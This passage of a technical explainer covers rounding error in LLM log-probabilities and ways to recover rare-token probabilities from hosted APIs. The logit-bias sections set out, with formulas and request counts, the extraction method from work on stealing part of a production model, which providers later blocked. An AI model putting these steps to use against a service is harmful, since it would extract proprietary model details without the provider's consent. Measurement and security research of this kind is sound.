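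Computing in bf16 can change logits by much more than one grid step. Wu and Xu compared two mathematically equivalent ways of computing attention. In fp32, all logits agreed to within 0.0001. In bf16, the largest difference across the vocabulary on each prompt averaged 2.08, more than 16 times the grid step of 0.125, and the most likely token changed on 8% of prompts. Most tokens move less than this maximum, but a particular rare token may not.

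In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much an fp32 output layer helps. They ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 maths problems in both bf16 and fp16, always choosing the most likely token. The table shows how many answers were identical in the two formats.

| What runs in fp32 | Identical answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 |
| Output layer, only when the top two logits nearly tie | 63 |
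| Output layer, for every token | 60 |
| All arithmetic, with weights still stored in bf16 or fp16 | 88 |
| Everything, including the stored weights | 100 |

In 30 of the 59 cases where the answers differed, the top two bf16 logits were exactly equal at the first differing token. An fp32 output layer can break such ties, but 40 answers still differed even when it was used for every token. The paper estimates with a rough formula that about 98% of TinyLlama's logit error comes from the output layer. The formula probably understates the errors from earlier layers, because otherwise the fp32 output layer should have removed most of the differences, not just a third.

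Results with 8-bit arithmetic separate the two sources more clearly. When only the output layer ran in 8 bits, recomputing it in fp32 at near-ties made all of TinyLlama's answers match. When every layer's matrix multiplications ran in 8 bits, the same fix gained one percentage point. Du and colleagues also found no gain in bf16 when the program processed eight prompts together.

Developers who train models by reinforcement learning meet the same problem, because they often generate text with one program and recompute its token probabilities with another. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) traces most of the disagreement between the two programs to the output layer, and computing that layer in fp32 brought their probabilities into agreement. For *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model, the developers also computed the attention softmax in fp32. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes adding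 further fp32 operations one by one, because an fp32 output layer wasn't enough. All three measure agreement between programs, which doesn't establish that the probabilities are accurate, because both programs could have the same error.

The error limits in the first table therefore cover only the final rounding. They are a minimum for the total error in a logprob.

### Testing one's own data for a grid

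The simplest test needs one top-20 list and no search. Subtracting the first logprob from each of the others cancels the shared constant, and the gaps should be multiples of a power of two if the logits were on a coarse grid. In the poem, the list that begins with "stands" starts like this:

| Token | Logprob | Gap from "stands" | Gap divided by 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stands | −1.291720 | 0 | 0 |
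| forget | −2.041720 | 0.750 | 6 |
| does | −2.291720 | 1.000 | 8 |
| whispers | −2.541720 | 1.250 | 10 |
| is | −3.041720 | 1.750 | 14 |
| forgot | −3.166720 | 1.875 | 15 |

The other 14 gaps are also multiples of 0.125. Some are not multiples of 0.25, so 0.125 is the largest step that fits. If the real step were 0.0625, all 19 gaps would be multiples of 0.125 only about once in 500,000 lists.

Exact ties are an even quicker sign. Nine of the 20 tokens in this list share a logprob with at least one other. The last two, "grows" and "lays", are both at −4.916720, and other tokens with the same value may have been left out, since the logits don't determine which tied tokens the service includes.

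A few precautions make the test more reliable:

- Use a temperature of 1 and no penalties. If the returned values are processed logprobs at another temperature, multiply the gaps by that temperature first.
- Allow for errors of about 0.00001, because fp32 rounding can change the last digits.
- Test lists from many prompts. The step depends on the size of the logits, so it can vary between prompts and even within a list.
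- If the gaps fit no single step, run the full search for the constant. Small bf16 logits, like those in the five-token example, have several different fine steps.

The step found this way can understate the error, because a multiple of 0.25 is also a multiple of 0.125. If the top logit is above 32 and the others are below 32, the gaps can be multiples of 0.125 even though the top logit is rounded to a multiple of 0.25. The row for 32 to 64 in the first table then gives a safer error limit.

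Someone with the model's weights can measure the errors directly. Recomputing only the output layer in fp32, from the same internal vectors, shows how much the final rounding changed each logprob. Rerunning the whole model in fp32 shows the effect of all the rounding in the bf16 arithmetic. For a log-ratio, both comparisons should use the pair of prompts and the token in question, since an average over the vocabulary may be a poor guide to the error for one rare token.

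## How much do log-probabilities change when the same query is repeated?

Repeating a query can shift an unlikely token's logprob by around 0.05 nats, a relative change of about 5% in its probability. In some models, the shift can probably be several times as large. It comes from rounding error, which depends on the order in which the provider's hardware adds numbers for each request.

### The order of addition

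In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give three numbers, 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose sum in bf16 depends on the order of addition. Neighbouring bf16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so adding less than 0.0039 to 1 leaves it at 1.

| Order | After the first addition | Final sum in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

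In fp32, both orders give 1.0043.

A logit comes from sums of thousands of terms. A graphics processor can split each sum into parts, add them up in parallel and then combine the results. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software chooses how to split the sums based on the size of its input, which varies with the batch (the group of requests a provider processes together). The terms can therefore be added in a different order each time the same prompt is sent. Successive requests may also go to different processors.

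Repeating a query usually gives the same results if the batch and the set-up stay the same. Wu and Xu repeated 25 prompts in each of nine set-ups of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and every logit was identical the second time. The variation looks random to outside users only because they can't see or control the batch.

### One changed logit moves every logprob

Yuan and colleagues also show the top five tokens at a position where two bf16 runs of the same question diverged. The last column is the change in logprob, calculated from their percentages.

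| Token | Run 1 | Run 2 | Change (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% | −0.06 |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% | +0.06 |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% | +0.06 |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% | +0.06 |
| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% | +0.06 |

A drop of one bf16 step (0.125) in the logit of "know" relative to the others explains the whole table. This made the normalising sum smaller, so every other logprob rose by 0.06. An unlikely token's logprob can therefore change even if its own logit doesn't. The gap between "need" and "have" stayed the same, so comparing two tokens within one response can remove some of the noise, unless one of them is the token whose logit changed.

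### Noise and fixed differences

Wu and Xu used 500 short prompts to measure how much the logits changed when they altered one part of the set-up at a time. The typical change in the table is a root-mean-square over all 152,064 vocabulary entries, calculated from the paper's figures. It only approximates the change in logprobs, because a shift shared by all logits does not affect logprobs. An engine is the software that runs the model.

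| What changed | Typical change | Largest change, average over prompts | Top token changed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, bf16 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.0% | Varies between requests |
| Hugging Face engine to vLLM, bf16 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.0% | Fixed |
| fp32 to bf16 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 1.8% | Fixed |
| fp32 to fp16 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.6% | Fixed |
| bf16 to 8-bit weights | 0.19 | 0.99 | 3.6% | Fixed |
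| Unfused to fused attention, bf16 | 0.35 | 2.08 | 8.0% | Fixed |

Only the first row shows run-to-run noise. The other rows show differences between set-ups, each of which gives the same result every time. But if a provider serves one model from several set-ups, the logprobs from a user's repeated requests will also reflect those differences and may fall into separate clusters.

The last row is the earlier comparison of two ways of computing attention that differ in accuracy. The unfused version rounds an intermediate result to bf16 between two matrix multiplications, while the fused version keeps it in fp32. Compared with a full fp32 run, the largest logit error averaged 2.07 for the unfused version and 0.26 for the fused one. Of the 10,000 tokens Wu and Xu drew from the unfused version, one had a probability about a billion times lower in fp32.

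The difference between bf16 and fp16 is also the same on every run. When Du and colleagues repeated TinyLlama's runs within one format, the results were identical. Between the formats, 59% of answers differed on the maths problems described earlier and up to 70% on programming tasks, yet the typical logit difference was only about 0.026. The number of changed answers is a poor measure of the error in a logprob, because a single near-tie between tokens can change the rest of an answer.

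Batch size has no simple effect on the noise. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches when they changed the other prompts in the batch on a single processor. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, but they compared runs on two and four processors, so their result is less relevant to repeated queries.

### Some models vary much more

A mixture-of-experts model, a common design for large models, sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts a token goes through. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the logprobs from two engines for one such model and one ordinary ("dense") model, using up to 256 of the most likely tokens at each of 6,000 positions.

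| | Dense | Mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference (nats) | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Differences above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.9% |
| Largest difference | 1.00 | 10.47 |

The two engines selected different experts in an average of 3.7 of the model's 24 layers. Even at positions where they selected the same experts in every layer, the standard deviation was 0.240, perhaps because their selections had differed earlier in the text. These are differences between engines, but a change of batch could also change which experts are selected, so log-probabilities from repeated queries to a mixture-of-experts model may vary more too.

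The average difference in log-probability can be small even when some tokens differ a lot. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.0008 nats per generated token between vLLM and the training software. This is a signed average, so positive and negative differences mostly cancel. When the differences are small, their average is about half their variance, which implies a typical difference of about 0.04 nats. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also found a small average difference with another model, but some tokens differed by nearly 1 nat, or a factor of nearly 2.7 in probability.

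### Do unlikely tokens vary more?

Unlikely tokens vary more than near-certain ones in logprob, but there is little sign that the variation keeps growing further down the list. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, prove that if no logit moves by more than a small amount ε, the logprob of a token with probability p moves by at most about

2ε(1 − p)

This is twice the change given earlier for a shift in one token's logit alone, because the other logits may move the opposite way. The limit is practically the same for a token at one in a thousand as for one at one in a billion. (Li and colleagues call the instability of extremely unlikely tokens "unbounded", but their own formula never exceeds 2ε.)

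The measurements mostly agree, though few test very unlikely tokens directly. Yu and colleagues found that how much a token's log-odds differed between engines barely depended on its probability. But they looked at generated tokens, which are seldom very unlikely, so most of the range they covered is close to certainty. Wu and Xu's figures cover the whole vocabulary, and nearly every token in it is unlikely. When they changed the batch size, the largest change among 152,064 logits was about 5.4 times the typical one. If all the logits varied equally and followed a normal distribution, the ratio would be about 4.6, so a large group of tokens can't vary far more than the rest.

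The logprobs of rare generated tokens tend to be slightly too high, because noise that raises a token's probability also makes the model more likely to generate it. Li and colleagues estimate the excess at one to two times the variance of the noise, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. With Yu and colleagues' figures, that is about 0.01 nats for the dense model and 0.1 to 0.2 nats for the mixture-of-experts model. Tokens near the list cut-off have a similar bias, since they appear only in responses where noise has raised their probability far enough.

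### Averaging can reveal small model changes

Chauvin and colleagues used averaged logprobs to check whether providers had changed their models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints and requested a single token. Chutes had 71 of the endpoints, Nebius 36 and OpenAI 19. The rest belonged to Lambda, Fireworks, xAI, Hyperbolic, Azure, Crusoe and DeepSeek.

Their test averages each token's logprob within each of two periods, using the list's cut-off value when a token is missing from a response. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To estimate how large a difference noise alone would produce, the test repeatedly shuffles the responses between the two groups and recalculates the statistic. A real change should give a larger difference than nearly all of the shuffles.

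Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They used ten responses from each version, with random traffic in the same batches. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.915 at telling altered models from the originals. It could detect changes as small as a single step of further training. A test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The logprob test's clearer advantage is price, since a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's rates would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

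On the real services, they found 37 likely changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of these affected open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI, Hyperbolic or DeepSeek. However, they flagged a change only if the average difference in logprob was above 1 nat and far outside the endpoint's normal variation. They would have missed a change that moved every logprob by half a nat, even though it would matter for many log-ratios.

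The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a month-long study of one endpoint has about a 7% chance of encountering a change. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Two providers said they couldn't share details, and one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

### What averaging can't remove

If the noise in a logprob has standard deviation s, the average of n independent repeats has a standard error of s/√n. Averaging doesn't reduce a fixed error, such as the third of a nat typical of unfused bf16 attention. Subtracting the logprob under another prompt doesn't reliably cancel that error either.

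A model update during the study can also bias the comparison between prompts. Suppose an added paragraph has no effect on a token's probability, and a user collects all the responses without the paragraph on Monday and all those with it on Friday. If an update on Wednesday raises the token's logprob by 0.5 under both prompts, the measured log-ratio is 0.5 instead of 0, and more repeats only make the wrong value look more certain. Alternating the two prompts throughout the week gives a log-ratio of about 0. This works only if the update affects both prompts equally, so it is still worth checking whether the logprobs change over time.

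### A procedure for repeated queries

1. Use identical text and settings for every repeat of a prompt, and measure the first generated token where possible. Later positions are comparable only if the output before them is the same. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), one repeat of a query gave a score of 3 a probability of 90% and another gave it 82%, but the two answers also had different formatting before the score.
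2. Send each prompt about ten times to estimate s, then choose n.
3. Alternate the prompts in the order A, B, B, A, and spread the requests over several hours. Requests sent together may share a batch, in which case they are not independent.
4. Save every full list with its time and the model version, and count the responses in which the token is missing. If it is missing from fewer than half of them, the median is still usable as long as it lies above all the cut-offs.
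5. Report n, the average logprob and the standard deviation for each prompt, along with the log-ratio and its standard error, √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n).
6. Compare the first half of the responses with the second half, for instance with Chauvin and colleagues' test.

The number of repeats needed depends heavily on the noise. To make a 10% increase in probability (0.095 nats) twice as large as its standard error, a user needs 3 repeats of each prompt if the standard deviation, s, is 0.05, but about 100 if s is 0.336. A standard deviation of exactly zero shows only that the results are repeatable or that the service is returning a stored response.

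General-purpose confidence limits aren't very useful for small probabilities. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) averages the probabilities from K calls and subtracts √(ln(1/η)/(2K)) to get a lower limit, where η is the accepted chance of error. With 30 calls and η = 0.05, this subtracts 0.22, so the lower limit is zero for any average below 0.22. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on how closely the responses agree, whereas the standard error of the logprobs does.

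### Batch-invariant inference

Someone who runs the model can remove the effect of the batch by using batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever the request sits in it. The usual method is to fix how the kernel divides and adds up its sums, even when another way would be faster for a particular batch.

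Batch invariance can make inference much slower. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that vLLM's batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long as ordinary vLLM. Keeping the batch shape constant, so that the ordinary kernels always add in the same order, took only 5.4–6.9% longer. *Detent* (2026) achieves batch invariance with a typical response time 8–11% above normal. In the same tests, vLLM's batch-invariant mode was 3.4 to 5.7 times slower than *Detent*.

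Batch invariance makes a logprob repeatable but not more accurate. With ordinary batching, small numerical shifts can move a logit back and forth between two neighboring bf16 values, so an average may be closer to the true value than any single response. Batch-invariant kernels return the same value each time, so averaging can't help. Reducing the rounding error then requires higher precision. According to Yuan and colleagues, running entirely in fp32 takes twice the memory and time of bf16.

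## How does a logit bias bring an unlisted token into view?

A large enough logit bias puts almost any token on the top-k list. If the returned logprobs include the bias, a user can remove its effect to calculate the token's original probability. OpenAI's API allowed this until March 2024, and a server running vLLM still does if its operator has chosen the right setting. The method fails on a service that calculates logprobs before applying the bias.

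### From the biased probability back to the original

A token's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal its logit minus a term that depends only on the other tokens, so a bias of b raises them by exactly b. If p is the original probability and p′ is the one the service reports, then

p′ / (1 − p′) = eᵇ × p / (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = p′ / (eᵇ(1 − p′) + p′)

Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, derives the same formula and points out that it needs only one request per token. The formula doesn't include the other tokens' logits, so the user doesn't have to know them.

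### Choosing the size of the bias

Suppose a token has a probability of 10⁻¹² (log-odds of −27.63) and the list cut-off is −5.77. The table shows the effect of different biases. The last column is calculated for a service that rounds its logprobs to six decimals.

| Bias | Reported probability p′ | 1 − p′ | Growth of an error in the reported logprob | Largest error in the recovered logprob (nats) |
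|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | not on the list | – | – | – |
| 25 | 0.067 | 0.93 | 1.1 | 0.0000005 |
| 27.6 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.000001 |
| 35 | 0.9994 | 0.00063 | 1,600 | 0.0008 |
| 40 | 0.999996 | 0.0000042 | 235,000 | 0.12 |
| 45 | 1 | 0 | – | nothing recovered |

A bias of 20 raises the token's logprob from −27.63 to only −7.63, still below the cut-off of −5.77. Reaching the cut-off requires a bias of at least 21.9.

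Too large a bias also makes the original probability hard to recover accurately. Once the biased token has nearly all the probability, its original probability has to be recovered from the small remainder, 1 − p′. An error of δ in the reported logprob becomes an error of about δ/(1 − p′) in the recovered one. At a bias of 40, the remainder is about 4 in a million, so errors grow about 235,000-fold. Even if the service returned every digit of an fp32 logprob, rounding inside an ordinary log-softmax could change the recovered probability by 1.4%.

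At a bias of 45, the remainder is 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is too small for fp32 to distinguish p′ from 1. The formula then gives p = 1/(0 + 1) = 1 for a token whose true probability is one in a trillion. A program should reject any biased logprob that is exactly zero, or so close to zero that rounding could account for most of it.

Errors grow with the size of the bias only if they enter after it is added, mostly in the normalising sum and the printed digits. Noise in the model's arithmetic enters earlier. If it raises the token's logit by 0.05, the token's log-odds rise by 0.05 with or without the bias, and the recovered logprob rises by the same amount.

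The user doesn't know the right bias but can find it by starting low and increasing it in steps of 10. Each failed attempt also lowers the upper limit on the token's probability. If the token is still missing at a bias of 10, its original logprob can be no higher than −5.77 − 10 = −15.77. If it is missing at 20, the limit falls to −25.77. At 30 it appears with p′ = 0.91, and errors grow only 12-fold. With this cut-off and step size, the growth at the first successful bias cannot exceed about 70-fold.

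Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, describe a similar approach in an existing program, openlogprobs, which starts with a low bias for the whole vocabulary and raises it for the tokens that haven't appeared yet. They also mention setting the bias to minus a rough estimate of the token's logprob, if one is available, which puts p′ near one half.

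### Subtracting a reference token

A reference token removes the need for a carefully chosen bias. The user picks a token that is already on the list, normally the most likely one, and leaves its logit alone while boosting the token of interest. As with any two tokens in one response, the normalising sum cancels in the gap between their logprobs. If y_i and y_R are the reported logprobs of the boosted token and the reference,

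y_i − y_R = z_i + b − z_R

Subtracting b leaves the original gap between the two tokens. Adding the reference token's logprob from an ordinary, unbiased request then gives

ln p_i = y_i − y_R − b + ln p_R

In the three-token example from the start, "fish" had a logprob of −14.127 and "yes" had −0.127. The table shows the effect of adding 20 to the logit of "fish".

| Token | Original logit | Logit after the bias | Reported logprob |
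|---|---|---|---|
| fish | −10 | 10 | −0.0028 |
| yes | 4 | 4 | −6.0028 |
| no | 2 | 2 | −8.0028 |

With the bias, the logprob of "fish" is 6 higher than that of "yes". Subtracting the bias of 20 gives −14, and adding the original logprob of "yes" gives −14.127, which is the correct logprob of "fish" without the bias.

An oversized bias causes little error because the subtraction never uses 1 − p′. For the earlier token at 10⁻¹², with a reference token whose original probability was one half, a bias of 45 makes the boosted token's logprob round to 0 and lowers the reference token's logprob to −18.06. The subtraction then gives 0 + 18.06 − 45 − 0.69 = −27.63, which is correct. The reference token's logprob still contains the information that the boosted token's logprob has lost. Even at a bias of 100, the reference token's logprob would be about −73, which fp32 can represent to within a few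 millionths.

Carlini and colleagues also use this method, but the formula in their paper has the wrong sign in front of the bias. The formula as written gives an answer off by twice the bias, or 80 nats for a bias of 40.

A user can boost up to k − 1 tokens in one request, which leaves a place on the top-k list for the reference token. If a boosted token is still missing, its logit was too low for that bias, and the user has to try again with a larger one. OpenAI limited the bias to 100, which Carlini and colleagues found was enough to bring every token onto the list with most models and the prompts they used.

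For a single rare token, the method takes two requests per prompt, one with the bias and one without, so a log-ratio between two prompts takes four. With a top-20 list, the same four requests cover up to 19 tokens. If the bias is the same under both prompts, it cancels in the log-ratio, which then depends only on the changes in the gap and in the reference token's logprob.

Reading the whole vocabulary is much more expensive. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimate 25,000 requests for one prompt, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a top-5 list. Using all five places for boosted tokens would reduce this to 20,000, but then there is no reference. The formula for each token becomes

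p_i = p′_i / (eᵇ(1 − S′) + S′)

where S′ is the sum of the five reported probabilities. With a large bias, S′ is almost 1, and the loss of precision is the same as in the single-token formula.

Carlini and colleagues compared the two approaches, along with a method for a service that returns only the top token's logprob. They counted how many bits of each recovered logit agreed with the true one.

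| Method | Bits of precision | Requests per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Four boosted tokens and a reference | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five boosted tokens, no reference | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top token only, with a bias of −1 on the token of interest | 6.1 | 1.0 |

The method without a reference was precise to 11.5 bits, or about one part in 2,900, whereas an fp32 number has 24 significant bits. It should have been faster, needing only 0.2 requests per logit, but Carlini and colleagues often had to change the bias and ask again, so it was both slower and less precise.

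The top-token method works because lowering one token's logit makes every other token slightly more likely. A bias of −1 on a token with probability p raises the top token's logprob by about 0.63p. For p = 0.01 the rise is 0.006, which is easy to see. For p = 10⁻¹² it is 6 × 10⁻¹³, which is far too small to detect in fp32 or in a list printed to six decimals, so the method can't measure very small probabilities.

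### When the service gives several different answers

The results of the biased and unbiased requests may not come from exactly the same computation. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API didn't always return the same output for the same request, possibly because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. Combining a gap from one copy with a reference logprob from another adds the difference between the copies to the result.

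Finlayson and colleagues solved this by leaving two tokens unboosted instead of one. A bias on other tokens doesn't change the gap between these two tokens' log probabilities, so the gap identifies which copy of the model produced a response. The user then combines only responses with matching gaps. The second unboosted token takes up another place on the list, and many requests reach a copy other than the one being measured. With four copies and a top-5 list, Finlayson and colleagues estimate 133,000 requests for the whole vocabulary instead of 25,000.

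Fingerprints are less reliable if the logits are in bf16 or the differences come from batching. When logits are rounded to multiples of 0.125, two computations can easily give the same gap between the top two tokens but different logits for a rare token. For one or two tokens, it is simpler to repeat both requests and average the results, as with any other noisy logprob.

### Boosting every candidate by the same amount

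Before March 2024, a common use of the bias was to fill the list with a fixed set of answers. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes setting the bias of certain tokens to 100 so that the list would contain only those tokens. An equal bias adds the same amount to each candidate's logit, so it preserves the ratios between their probabilities. But a bias this large raises the candidates' total probability to practically 1, which hides their original total, just as renormalising over the candidates does. If "True" and "False" have original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, a bias of 100 on both makes the service report 0.667 and 0.333. It would report the same numbers if both original probabilities were a million times lower.

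Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, used a logit bias to get candidate logprobs from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested whether the models could follow chains of beliefs about other people's beliefs by asking if statements about short stories were true or false. The first set of candidates was "True", "False", "TRUE" and "FALSE", and the second was "true", "false", "Yes" and "No". Street and colleagues left out "Yes" and "No", added up the probabilities of the three spellings of each answer, and divided each sum by the total for all six.

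This procedure gives a valid ratio of "True" to "False", and only the ratio matters for choosing between two answers. A bias as large as 100 would lose the absolute probabilities, but the study didn't need them. Combining the two sets is difficult because each has its own normalising sum. This invented example shows what can go wrong with a bias of 100.

| Token | Set | Original probability | Reported probability |
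|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.6 | 0.664 |
| False | 1 | 0.3 | 0.332 |
| TRUE | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| FALSE | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| true | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.091 |
| false | 2 | 0.0009 | 0.818 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.045 |
| No | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.045 |

The original probabilities give the "true" spellings 67% of the total for the six tokens. Adding up the reported values instead gives them 40%, which reverses the answer. The second set has only 0.1% of the model's probability but counts as much as the first.

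This would affect the study only if Street and colleagues pooled the reported values without rescaling them first. They say that choosing the single most likely candidate gave almost identical results, but that method would also pick "false" in this example, so the check isn't decisive. GPT-4 got 89% of the belief questions right, so pooling can't have made many of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 got 52%, close to guessing, so pooling could have made many of its answers wrong.

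A reference token, one without a bias, would have solved the problem. OpenAI's lists had five places at the time, so four boosted candidates left room for one. In the example, the fifth token in the second response would be "True", at −93.7. Subtracting the bias from its gaps to "true" and "false" puts all the candidates on one scale. An unbiased request would then also give their absolute probabilities.

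### Suppressing known tokens to see the next ones

Boosting works only for tokens the user has thought of. To find the tokens ranked just below the list, a user can instead give the listed tokens a large negative bias. This removes them from the list, and the next k tokens take their places.

If the known tokens have a total probability of S, a bias of −b reduces their share of the normalising sum from S to Se⁻ᵇ. The unknown tokens have 1 − S, as before. Every reported probability is therefore too high by the same factor, and Finlayson's formula corrects for it:

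p_i = p′_i × (1 − S + Se⁻ᵇ)

With a bias of −100, the last term is negligible, so the factor is the leftover probability, which was 20.3% in the earlier list of five greetings. If the first newly visible token has a reported probability of 3.5%, its original probability is 0.035 × 0.203, or about 0.7%.

The formula shows how to join the new probabilities with the earlier ones. Simply putting the two lists together would be wrong, because a new softmax has made the new probabilities add up to 100%. A reply in the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* gives this as the reason they can't be joined.

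The person who started the thread found that a word stayed on the list after they tried to suppress it. They had probably used the wrong token number, since the same word can have separate tokens with and without a leading space or a capital letter, and each needs its own bias.

Errors accumulate when the user repeats the process. Suppose the five new tokens have 12% of the reported probability. The leftover for the next round is then 0.203 × 0.88, or 0.179. After many rounds, the leftover is the product of all these factors, and the error in its logarithm is the sum of the errors in their logarithms. If each factor is off by 0.01 nats, every logprob recovered after 30 rounds is off by 0.3 nats if the errors are all in the same direction, or typically by about 0.05 nats if they are independent.

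The first factor can be the largest source of error. After "Bene" in the poem, the 20 listed tokens leave a probability of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for all the others, and their printed probabilities are too coarse to show the actual amount. The order of the next 20 tokens would be right, but the formula couldn't give their probabilities.

Both problems disappear if the user suppresses everything except the most likely token and uses that as the reference. Each new token's logprob then follows directly from its gap to the reference, without computing the leftover probability. The reference takes up one place on each list, but because it is the same in every round, errors from earlier rounds don't carry over.

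Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI limited each request to 300 biased tokens. Suppression could therefore reach only about the 305th most likely token with a top-5 list, or the 320th with a top-20 list. Boosting did not have this limit, because each request needed a bias only on the tokens being measured.

### Computing the rest from a measured subset

Someone who needs the whole distribution for many prompts can save requests, because all the logits at a position depend on only d internal numbers. Finlayson and colleagues first measure the full distribution for d prompts by boosting. For any new prompt, each token's gap from a fixed reference is a weighted sum of its gaps under the stored prompts, with the same weights for every token. The user measures about d tokens, solves for the weights and computes all the other gaps. Unlike the earlier method of recovering a distribution from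 d + 1 logprobs, this one doesn't require the model's output matrix. With d = 4,096 and a top-5 list, each new prompt takes about 1,000 requests instead of 25,000, but measuring the stored distributions takes about 100 million.

The calculation is very sensitive to rounding if some of the measured tokens carry nearly the same information. Suppose there are two weights, u and v, and the measured gaps are u + v and u + 1.001v. An error of 0.001 in the second gap changes v by 1 and u by −1, so a third token at u + 3v is wrong by 2 nats. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use logprobs to reconstruct hidden prompts in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They got better results with d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first d in the vocabulary, and they suspect that some of the first d were nearly redundant in this way. Rounding to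 bf16 adds further error because it changes each logit separately, so the weighted sums no longer fit exactly. For one rare token, boosting it directly takes fewer measurements and is more accurate.

### OpenAI's change in March 2024

OpenAI blocked this method on 3 March 2024 by returning logprobs computed before applying the bias. Carlini and colleagues had warned providers in December 2023 that the recovered logits revealed details of a model's last layer. According to the blog post for their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API first and OpenAI followed shortly after. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so it did not need to change its API.

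OpenAI's users noticed the change at once. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, the user whose list had contained only chosen tokens found that the bias still influenced the generated text but no longer changed the logprobs. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another user reported that from 4 March suppression no longer removed tokens from the list, and that the list could now have 20 tokens instead of 5. Ordinary users could no longer use the bias to see tokens outside those 20.

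A reply in *Logit_bias not working as expected* explains how a model's output and the returned logprobs can now disagree. The bias made the model answer "B", although the logprobs still showed "The" and "Option" as more likely. Using a bias to make the model output a rare token doesn't reveal that token's logprob, because OpenAI returns only the placeholder −9999.0 for it.

Old code may still run but give wrong answers. Suppose a listed token has an unbiased probability of 0.02, and a program written in 2023 adds a bias of 10. The service still returns 0.02. The program then corrects for a bias that this value doesn't include, and reports a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷, about 22,000 times too low.

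A small bias on a token that is already visible is enough to test whether any service's logprobs include the bias. If they do, adding 2 to the second token on the list should change its gap from the first by exactly 2. Otherwise, the gap will stay the same apart from noise. A large bias is a poor test, because it can push the other tokens off a short list.

### Servers that still include the bias

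By default, the logprobs a vLLM server returns don't include the logit bias. According to vLLM's documentation, the default raw mode copies the logprobs before doing anything else. The software then converts the logits to fp32, removes forbidden tokens, adds the logit bias, applies penalties and, when sampling at random, divides by the temperature and applies filters such as top-p. To get logprobs that include the bias, the operator has to start the server with --logprobs-mode set to processed_logprobs.

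Converting the logit to fp32 before adding the bias avoids an extra rounding error. If a server added a bias of 100 to a bf16 logit of −10 and kept the result in bf16, the new logit would be near 90, where bf16 values are 0.5 apart. Rounding could then shift the logit by up to a quarter of a nat, and comparing it with the reference token couldn't remove that error.

The processed mode also includes every other adjustment, so the temperature should be 1, with no penalties and no filters. Top-p is the riskiest of these because a boosted token may have 99.99% of the probability, in which case a top-p of 0.95 would remove every other token, including the reference. If the temperature T isn't 1, the reported gap is (z_i + b − z_R)/T, so the user must multiply it by T before subtracting the bias.

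Older vLLM servers running V0 probably include the bias in their logprobs by default, since V0 computed logprobs from the adjusted logits it used for sampling, according to a comment in vLLM's code. Upgrading to V1 can therefore break the method in the same way as OpenAI's change, without causing an error.

People who run their own server seldom need this method, because they can raise the list limit and read the rare token's logprob directly. It is more useful to customers of a hosted service that keeps the limit at 20 but uses the processed mode. It is unclear whether any large hosted service still includes the bias in its logprobs, and a software update may change this, so the small-bias test is worth repeating before each set of measurements.

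## What can be measured when only generated text responds to the bias?

When a service computes logprobs before applying the bias, as OpenAI has done since March 2024, the bias still changes which token the model generates. A user can therefore infer a rare token's original probability from the generated tokens, even if the service returns no logprobs. This takes more requests than reading a biased logprob, but far fewer than sampling without a bias.

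### Sampling without a bias

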